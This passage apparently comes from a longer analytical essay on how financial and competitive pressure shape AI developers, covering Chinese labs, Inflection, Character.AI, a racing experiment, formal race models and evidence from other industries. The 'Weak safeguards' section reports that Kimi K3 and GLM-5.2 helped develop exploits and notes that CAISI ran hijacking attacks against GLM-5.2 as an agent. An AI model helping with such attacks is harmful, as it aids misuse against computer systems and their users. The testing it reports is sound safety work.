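Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are better cases for studying financial pressure, because none of them had a hedge fund to pay its bills. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, lost about 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025. MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of that year, partly because of an accounting charge. Both sold shares in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026, and each raised around $600 million, which OpenAI would spend in about five days at its 2026 rate.

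Competition had made their finances worse. In May 2024 DeepSeek cut the price of its V2 model to 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of what GPT-4 Turbo cost. Liang said this still left a small profit. Zhipu responded first, but Liang noted that it cut only the price of a basic model. ByteDance then cut the price of its best model to match DeepSeek's, and other large companies followed. Liang thought these companies were selling at a loss, which they could cover from their other businesses. Start-ups had to compete with those prices using investors' money.

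Moonshot spent heavily on advertising its Kimi chatbot in 2024, but after DeepSeek's R1 came out, it cut its advertising and concentrated on building better models. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet. This is one of the better examples of pressure sharpening a developer's performance, though the pressure came from a rival at least as much as from a lack of money.

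Investors then became far more generous. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) describes the company's third funding round in half a year. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion but raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to the Bloomberg report *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. By October the valuation was about $50 billion, and Moonshot was preparing to go public in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (Kitson, 2026).

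The investors were excited about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and which approached the performance of the best American models. That was remarkable for a company whose annualised revenue the month before was $300 million, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. But Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had told staff at the start of the year that the company held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to go public. Like Anthropic in 2025, it had far less money than its main rivals but enough for its own plans.

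| Developer | Valuation in 2026 | Revenue | Stock market | Index score, late October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | about $50 billion | $300 million annualised (June 2026) | Hong Kong, planned for early 2027 | 46 |
| Zhipu | about $65 billion | $105 million (2025) | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | about $90 billion | a few hundred million dollars hoped for in 2026 | Shanghai, reportedly planned for 2027 | 32 |

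The scores are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kimi, Moonshot's model, scored two points higher than Meta's Muse Wonder did in November, although Moonshot was worth less than Meta's annual profit.

How close these companies came to the frontier depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best model with open weights, or with open weights promised, was 12 points behind the leader on the October version of its index, compared with 3 points on the previous version. The new version relies much more on private questions and on long practical tasks. Chinese developers may have trained their models on the public questions, intentionally or not, or their models may be worse at long tasks. CAISI noticed a similar difference between public and private tests with V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI's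 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

### Did they learn from their rivals' models?

*Distillation* means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did with V3. Distilling a competitor's model can save a lot of expensive research and data labelling, but it usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

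OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After Moonshot released K3, a White House official repeated the distillation accusation against the company and said it had trained K3 on Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from using. Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about this. DeepSeek had earlier denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI to train R1, but acknowledged that its pretraining web pages probably contained some text written by other companies' models.

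If the accusations are true, scarcity explains less of these companies' efficiency, because their rivals paid for part of the work. Moonshot would also have been less short of good chips than it appeared. Distillation can't explain everything. A company still needs skill and computing power to train a model with trillions of parameters, and nobody accuses DeepSeek of copying the engineering described in its V3 report. But distillation makes it hard to tell how well a poorer developer could do without richer ones to learn from.

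The British and American governments' testing institutes examined K3 together. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the best models tested did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model that learned from Claude's public answers would see few examples of work that Claude refuses to do. But the results are weak evidence of distillation, because the institutes ran only a limited set of tests and Moonshot may have given less attention to hacking than to other skills.

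### Weak safeguards

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack computer systems. GLM-5.2 did somewhat better in CAISI's tests. It refused most openly malicious requests, and none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it while it was working as an agent. But it never refused to help develop an exploit in ten practical tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Both models have open weights, so anyone with the right skills can remove their safeguards.

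Legal and commercial pressure probably matters more here than a company's finances. American developers face lawsuits, new state laws and business customers who ask about safety, while a Chinese company that gives its model away has less to lose when a foreigner misuses it. A shortage of money is another possible explanation, since safety work costs money and Zhipu was losing a lot of it. But CAISI found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models in 2025, when Liang's hedge fund was paying all its bills, so a company that didn't depend on investors had the problem too.

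### Inflection gave up with money in the bank

Inflection AI tried to compete at the frontier and dropped out within two years. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion, nearly twice as much as Anthropic's first two rounds combined, at a valuation of $4 billion. It planned to build a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

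Inflection's models were good. In March 2024 it announced one that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the computing power for training. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their roughly 70 colleagues. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models, which let Inflection give investors back slightly more than they had put in. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses.

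Inflection's product failed before its money ran out. Its chatbot, Pi, was designed to be friendly and supportive. About a million people used it each day, while ChatGPT had more than a hundred million users a week. Pi was free, and Inflection had no obvious way to pay for its next model, which would have cost much more than the last. Investors might have given it another billion dollars, but only if they believed that Pi could catch up or that businesses would buy something else from the company.

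This was financial pressure of a sort, because a developer can see that it will run short long before it does. But a more precarious position would not obviously have helped Inflection. It was already a small company with an efficient model and the focus that people say pressure provides, but the single product it focused on brought in almost no money.

### Character.AI lost its founders before its lawsuits

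Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google would not release, and left to found Character.AI in 2021. Their service let people talk to invented characters and was very popular with teenagers. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023. Like OpenAI and Google, it trained its own models.

Building its own large models became too expensive for Character.AI. In August 2024 Google hired the company's two founders and some of its researchers, and licensed its technology for $2.7 billion. Most of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders. The company then largely stopped building large models of its own. Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become extremely hard to finance even for a very well-funded start-up.

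In the first widely reported lawsuit, filed two months later, a mother in Florida said the service had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son in February 2024. Other families sued over deaths and self-harm. In November 2025 the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which meant losing some of its keenest users.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed to its "inability to generate sufficient cash flows". In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32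 million, about 3 per cent of its value in 2023.

Character.AI had planned to pay for frontier models with a cheap entertainment service, but that strategy failed, and the company abandoned it before anyone sued it over a death. The lawsuits and the loss of young users, however, came from faults in the product, which let children form intense attachments to a chatbot without enough protection. The boy in Florida died when Character.AI was still a fashionable start-up that investors valued at a billion dollars. Its founders had left Google partly because they found it too cautious about chatbots, so the company probably took risks more by choice than out of desperation. The harm then worsened its shortage of money, whereas the argument for distortion assumes that the shortage comes first and leads to the harm.

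### Why successful survivors are misleading

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of drawing conclusions from the companies that succeeded while ignoring those that failed. In an invented example, two of ten developers short of money reach the frontier, as do four of ten with plenty.

| Invented example | Reached the frontier | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers short of money | 2 | 8 | 20% |
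| Ten developers with plenty of money | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The comfortable developers were twice as likely to succeed as the first group, but a journalist who interviewed only the first group's two successful founders would hear that a lack of money had forced them to focus. The founders might sincerely believe this, but the eight companies that failed were under the same pressure, and many of them may have focused just as hard. Anthropic is one of the survivors whose founders get interviewed, and few people ask what Inflection learned from its small budget.

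Even a full count would not prove that money doubles a developer's chances. Investors avoid companies with weak teams or bad ideas, so the companies short of money may have been worse from the start. A fair comparison would need companies that were equally promising when they started, and the frontier has too few companies for that.

Liang's July 2024 interview offers a way to choose companies before knowing how they did. He predicted that two or three of DeepSeek's six main start-up rivals in China would survive. Those six are usually taken to be Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By early 2026, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot had released strong models and raised large sums, and StepFun was still building its own models. Baichuan had narrowed its focus to medical AI, and 01.AI had stopped training very large models. So at least two of the six, all of which depended on investors,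 gave up on the frontier, and only Moonshot clearly came close to it.

Whether a company counts as short of money also depends on when its finances are judged. Moonshot would count as financially comfortable in October 2026, but it designed K3 before most of the money arrived. Similarly, Anthropic built Claude Code before its largest funding rounds.

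## An experiment on falling behind in a race

An experiment lets researchers set the pressures on developers, whereas company histories can't show what Anthropic or Moonshot AI would have done with different finances or weaker rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online to play rival technology companies and recorded when they took risks to get ahead.

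### The rules of the game

In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 points more that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so neither player knew when the race would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

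Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated what two simple strategies would earn on average.

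| Expected points for a player who | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| always plays Safe against the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| always plays Unsafe against the same | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| always plays Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| always plays Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In the two riskier groups, players would do far better if both stayed Safe. But a player who expects the other to play Unsafe every time earns more by doing the same than by always playing Safe. People who worry about AI races describe a similar trap.

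### Two predictions that failed

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, although the higher risk made that choice much more costly. Their choice of gamble didn't predict their behaviour in the race either.

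The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, where players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in the fuller analysis described below. The added group is also hard to compare with the others because the researchers recruited it later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

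### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The claim in the study's title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. They looked for what predicted an Unsafe choice in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. Among players who had just played Safe themselves and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). At those odds, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time.

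Position also mattered, at least when both players had just played Safe. In that case, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (log-odds coefficient of −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048).

But in this game, a player's position is hard to separate from their inclination to play Unsafe. Unsafe gains only half a step on Safe, so a player who is one step ahead must have chosen Unsafe two more times than the opponent. People who like playing Unsafe tend to get ahead and then keep playing it, which could hide a tendency for leaders to ease off. Fernández Domingos and Han partly corrected for this by including each player's first-round choice in the analysis. This was reasonable, but without it the effect of position was not significant (p = 0.113).

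The effect also changed sign after a player's own Unsafe move. Adding up the coefficients gives the following estimates.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | multiplied by 0.74 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | multiplied by 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | multiplied by 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | multiplied by 1.23 |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe took more risks when ahead (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170) and fewer when behind. These players made most of the decisions, since people chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position for all situations, it was slightly positive and not significant at the 5 per cent level. So the title overstates the result. Falling behind may tempt a cautious player to take a risk, but the data don't show that it makes players in general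 more reckless.

The finding about opponents holds up better, though it is also weaker in the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move, and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so these associations don't prove that one move caused the next.

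Language models are not an easy way to check the human results. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up involving both of the original researchers, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their opponents and to being behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score.

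### Why the experiment doesn't test a shortage of money

The experiment tested the competitive pressure of falling behind a rival rather than financial pressure. Players had no budget to manage or bills to pay, so nobody had to leave the race for lack of money. They received £2 for taking part regardless of the result. A losing player could keep choosing Safe until the end, which a developer without funds cannot do.

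The rules did give losing players a financial reason to take risks, independent of fear. A player who stayed behind couldn't suffer a setback, however often they had played Unsafe. One who caught up risked losing perhaps 15 points of earnings for a chance at 100. This resembles gambling for resurrection, except that the players had no debts and the incentive came from the rules about who suffers a setback. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player could even earn more by staying behind on purpose. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe earns about 16.6 points on average. Playing Unsafe from the start earns only 6.8, because a player who ties can suffer a setback.

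All the players also had a rival, so the experiment can show how people react to events within a competition, but not how much competition itself raises risk-taking. To test financial pressure, researchers could charge players for each round, remove anyone who ran out of money, and start some players with much more money than others. If the poorer players chose Unsafe more often at the same position in the race, a shortage of money would be the likely reason.

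The stakes were also tiny, and most of the players were in their twenties, whereas an executive has advisers, a reputation and months to decide. I expect the tendency to take risks in response to a rival's risks to carry over to executives better than any of the percentages.

### Where the formal models began

Economists and philosophers assume that developers calculate correctly, and ask when racing would still be the best choice. The earliest well-known model of this kind for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which a journal published in 2016. In the model, each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus care, builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's level of care.

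Suppose two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and that skill can matter as much as cutting corners. If neither team knows how skilled anyone is, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know how skilled everyone is, it rises to 67 per cent. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent.

In this model, either the leader or a laggard may be the reckless one, depending on what the teams know. Knowing each other's skill is dangerous because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. A team that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Anthropic's revised pledge, which ties delays to competitors' conduct, has a similar logic. When teams know only their own skill, the weakest ones take the least care.

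### When two firms keep racing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

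The result depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, with no lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing regardless |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together, and the upper limit is what a firm gets by speeding up alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too, so neither firm wants to slow down first.

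Even in the cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger, because only the most advanced model creates risk, and the leader waits. The trailing firm's haste is therefore less worrying here than in the experiment.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that knowledge increases danger, because the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. Real developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, also considers trust between firms. If stopping is permanent and each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster strikes.

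### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure why developers race. He considers three labs during a "takeoff", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that at full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

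Gan then asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. A common rule for all three labs would require the delay to remove 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A lab acting alone would require 8.25 points. Of these, 0.25 again makes up for the later profits, and 0.5 arises because a catastrophe would hurt all three labs but each counts only its own loss. The remaining 7.5 arises because a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the market.

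| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it does responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize.

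The contest's large share results partly from an assumption. Gan had no direct measurement of how much arriving early helps a lab win, so he assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and set the contest's strength to match. The contest's share therefore includes whatever impatience and shared danger don't explain, which could include the effects of financial pressure.

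His result on acting alone is still useful. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

### Money in the models

No developer can go bankrupt in most of these models. Armstrong and colleagues give their teams no budget. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing to develop AI and always earn a profit. Gan's labs double their computing power every six months whatever they do, and he leaves customer revenue out of the calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes the high upfront cost of training a frontier model, but attributes haste to the fear of coming second.

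*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to including a shortage of money. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of disaster reverses at a critical number of firms. Beyond that number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. So neither rich nor poor developers are safer in every market. The model limits firms' resources but doesn't include the danger of running out.

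*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, also has a budget, but of computing power rather than cash. It limits how much service to customers a lab can give up for safety research.

Financial pressure could enter Gan's main model through impatience, because a company that needs money soon puts a lower value on later profits. Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. With three labs, each percentage point added to that rate adds three points to the hazard that a month's delay must remove for a lab to accept it. At 2.5 per cent a month, impatience would add as much to this threshold as the contest does. At 5 per cent, the invented rate used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's "time-discounted revenue", it would add twice as much, and a lab would refuse any delay that removed less than 22.5 points of hazard. Nobody has measured how far a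 funding shortage raises a developer's discount rate, so the calculation shows only that money could matter a great deal in such a race.

A shortage of money could also slow the race if a developer that needed revenue used chips it had meant for research to serve paying customers, but Gan's model can't capture this effect.

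## Money, pressure and quality in science, drug development and airlines

In other industries, a new law or a market crash has sometimes changed companies' finances for reasons that had little to do with how good the companies were. Economists can compare those companies with similar ones that the change barely affected, which helps separate the effects of money from those of talent and luck.

### Racing to solve protein structures

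The most careful study of rushing, Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examines pressure from rivals rather than money. It looks at structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. A public database scores how well each published structure fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

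Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They estimated how promising each protein had looked before the work began, using facts such as how many earlier papers discussed it. More promising proteins attracted more teams, and one at the 90th percentile of promise was about 60 per cent more likely to end up in a race than one at the 10th.

Competing teams did worse work on promising proteins, but those proteins might have been harder. Hill and Stein therefore compared these teams with publicly funded consortia that set out to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the consortia's quality should have fallen just as much on promising proteins. It fell less, and the difference between the two declines gives an estimate of the effect of competition.

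| Comparison | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Competing teams, promising against unpromising proteins | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the consortia's trend | over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey, rival likely against rival unlikely | 6 months less | score for planned checks 3.4% lower |

If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.4 standard deviations takes an average structure to about the 34th percentile. The main weakness of this estimate is that the consortia worked on simpler and less studied proteins, so their work may not show how university teams would have behaved without rivals.

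The survey avoids that problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told a random half that a rival was probably working on it too. The scientists told about a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and they planned to skip very few checks. But scientists may not like to admit that they would cut corners, and the database shows a larger loss of quality. More than 8,000 researchers answered the same questions in a wider survey, and in most fields competition had similar effects.

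A fairly mild penalty for losing a race was enough to make scientists hurry. Hill and Stein measured the penalty in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). The team that comes second is nearly 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top journal and gets 21 per cent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

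### Drug companies that expected more money

In late 2003 the US government created Medicare Part D, which extended public insurance for older people to the drugs they take at home. Companies that already sold such drugs could expect a windfall if their patents lasted long enough. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) uses this windfall to study what drug companies do when they expect to become richer.

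The law also gave companies a reason to develop more drugs for older people, whether or not the companies had more money. To remove that effect, Krieger and his co-authors compared companies that relied equally on older customers and had equally long-lasting patents overall, but differed in which of their drugs those patents protected. Suppose two companies each sell one drug that earns 75 per cent of its revenue from older patients and another that earns 50 per cent. Each has one patent with years left to run, which protects the 75 per cent drug at the first company and the 50 per cent drug at the second. The first company can expect more money from the law, although both have the same reason to develop new drugs for older people.

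Across 270 companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the windfall led to 11 per cent more new drug candidates. Most of the additional candidates had chemical structures unlike those of earlier drugs, and the number of near-copies did not increase. The companies also developed more drugs for children, which a larger market among older people can't explain.

Novel drugs are risky but worth more on average. One standard deviation of extra novelty cut a candidate's chance of approval by 24 per cent and raised the estimated value of its patent by about 10 per cent. So companies had been passing up good bets, even though most of them weren't short of cash. They began developing more drugs in 2004, two years before the new insurance took effect. Krieger and colleagues think that companies avoid risky projects because a failure might force them to raise money on bad terms later.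 Having what would be called a longer runway at an AI developer made these companies more willing to take risks.

Companies responded strongly to the law if they had held little cash before it, while those with plenty showed no clear response. That fits the explanation, though the difference between the two groups wasn't always statistically significant.

These companies took more risks when they expected more money, whereas the theory of gambling for resurrection predicts that companies take more risks when they are close to ruin. But all of them already had an approved drug, and drug companies borrow relatively little, so their owners still had a lot to lose.

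*Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation* examines the same law and reaches the less hopeful conclusion that companies responded mostly with established scientific approaches, though they tried some new combinations. It measures the effect of a larger market, whereas Krieger and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of having more money. Companies may favor familiar projects when pursuing a larger market but try unfamiliar ones when they are more financially secure. The two studies also define novelty differently, which could explain some of the disagreement.

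### More patents for each dollar

The best evidence that scarcity sharpens performance comes from American listed companies. In *Less is More* (2013), Almeida, Hsu and Li counted companies' patents, and later citations to them, per dollar of research spending and per employee. Companies that found it harder to raise money did better on all these measures.

The three economists looked for sudden changes in companies' finances, because good companies might need less outside money, or small ones might be both poorer and more inventive. In 1989 the market for junk bonds, the high-interest debt of riskier companies, collapsed. Companies that had relied on it then improved their efficiency by 12 to 27 per cent of the average, compared with companies that had no credit rating. In a separate test, unexpected pension contributions that the law required had a similar effect.

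However, efficiency is a ratio, so it can rise while a company invents less. A hypothetical company spends $100 million on research and gets 50 patents. After losing funding, it keeps only its best projects and gets 36 patents for $60 million. Patents per million dollars rise 20 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.6, but total patents fall 28 per cent. The company may have wasted nothing before the cut, since its weaker projects could still have been worth their cost.

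Almeida and colleagues argue that real companies wasted money. The effect was largest where a company had spare cash and few good investments, or little competition to keep its managers careful. Gredil, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Capital and the Innovative Efficiency of Public Firms*, also found that companies became more efficient when capital grew more expensive, by about 11 per cent of average yearly output. They report an increase in the number of successful patent applications, which is harder to dismiss as arithmetic.

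The newly constrained companies in *Less is More* also produced a smaller share of patents outside their existing expertise. *More Cash, Less Innovation* (2020), by the same three economists and Kevin Tseng, examines a tax break on foreign profits that American multinationals brought home. Companies that used the tax break explored more outside their expertise, but their patents became less valuable. This happened only in companies with weak competition, few institutional shareholders or an overconfident chief executive.

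Both this research and the drug study found that money leads companies to explore, but their findings differ on whether the exploration is worthwhile. Unlike many of the multinationals, drug companies must persuade a regulator that a new product works, which may discourage their managers from pursuing bad ideas.

*Research and/or Development?*, by Filippo Mezzanotti and Timothy Simcoe, separates the effects of money and rivalry unusually well. It compares companies that had to refinance large debts during the 2008 financial crisis with companies that didn't. Those that had to refinance cut research but left development, the work of turning ideas into products, almost untouched. They cut development only when companies with similar technology also had to refinance. Mezzanotti and Simcoe conclude that companies protect development for fear of falling behind rivals.

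### How much slack is best?

In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that those with moderate slack reported more valuable innovations than those with little or a lot. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Their explanation was that slack makes experimentation possible but weakens discipline.

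The curve is plausible but doesn't prove that slack was the cause. A department might have moderate slack because it had innovated successfully, and the same managers reported on both slack and innovation. The data also come from only two companies, so the pattern may not hold generally.

Later work is mixed. Accounting data on American listed companies from 1993 to 2011 show a similar curve for research spending, although spending is not the same as innovation. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese technology companies, found the reverse for overall performance, where companies with little or much slack did better than those in the middle. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* found that most of the turning points in its curves fell outside the range of its data. So for nearly all the companies, more slack was either good or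 bad, depending on the type of slack.

Even if the inverted U is real, nobody knows where its peak lies for a frontier developer, so people on either side of the debate can place Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta wherever it suits their case.

### Security and the freedom to fail

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biology research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose scientists, let them change direction and was lenient at their first review, after five years. The National Institutes of Health mostly funded specific projects for shorter terms and was less forgiving of failure. Azoulay and his colleagues matched Hughes scientists with others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, then followed both groups' publications.

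The Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. But the institute picked scientists it thought would flourish, and matching can't account for everything its judges noticed. An appointment also brought generous funding and prestige as well as patience, so the study can't show which of them mattered most.

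*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, 2013) deals with the selection problem through a laboratory experiment in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Players explored more, and found the best strategy more often, when they were rewarded for later success and not penalized for early failure. The threat of losing the job for poor early results made them explore less. The risk of failing to raise the next funding round would be a similar threat for an AI developer, though the players had only a few dollars at stake.

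Longer funding may matter less for established researchers than these results suggest. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made tenured professors somewhat more willing to take risks, but not others, who still had to worry about their jobs. Both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed. All these effects were small. Myers and Tham infer that scientists race partly to win resources. Competitive and financial pressure are linked in the same way at OpenAI.

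### Airline profits and accidents

Critics also fear that AI developers short of money will neglect safety. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this effect in 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents afterward, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers.

Accidents are so rare that the size of profit's effect on safety is uncertain, and a 1986 study by Devra Golbe found no clear link. Sunder Raghavan and Dawna Rhoades (2005) extended the data to 2002 and again found that higher profits went with better safety, mainly at small regional airlines. None of these studies could use a windfall or sudden loss that hit some airlines at random, so bad management could explain the link by causing both losses and accidents.

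Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) came closer to showing causation in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They used several sources of unexpected cash gains and losses at American companies, and found that worker injuries rose after losses and fell after gains. They also found that a company's value fell substantially as its injury rate rose, so saving money at workers' expense did not benefit the companies.

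Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013) found that airlines lost more bags and ran later when they were in financial distress, but that service improved once they entered bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law protects an airline from its creditors while it reorganises, which gives it time to spend money on service again. Struggling to avoid default seems to harm service more than being short of money does.

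### What happens after a listing

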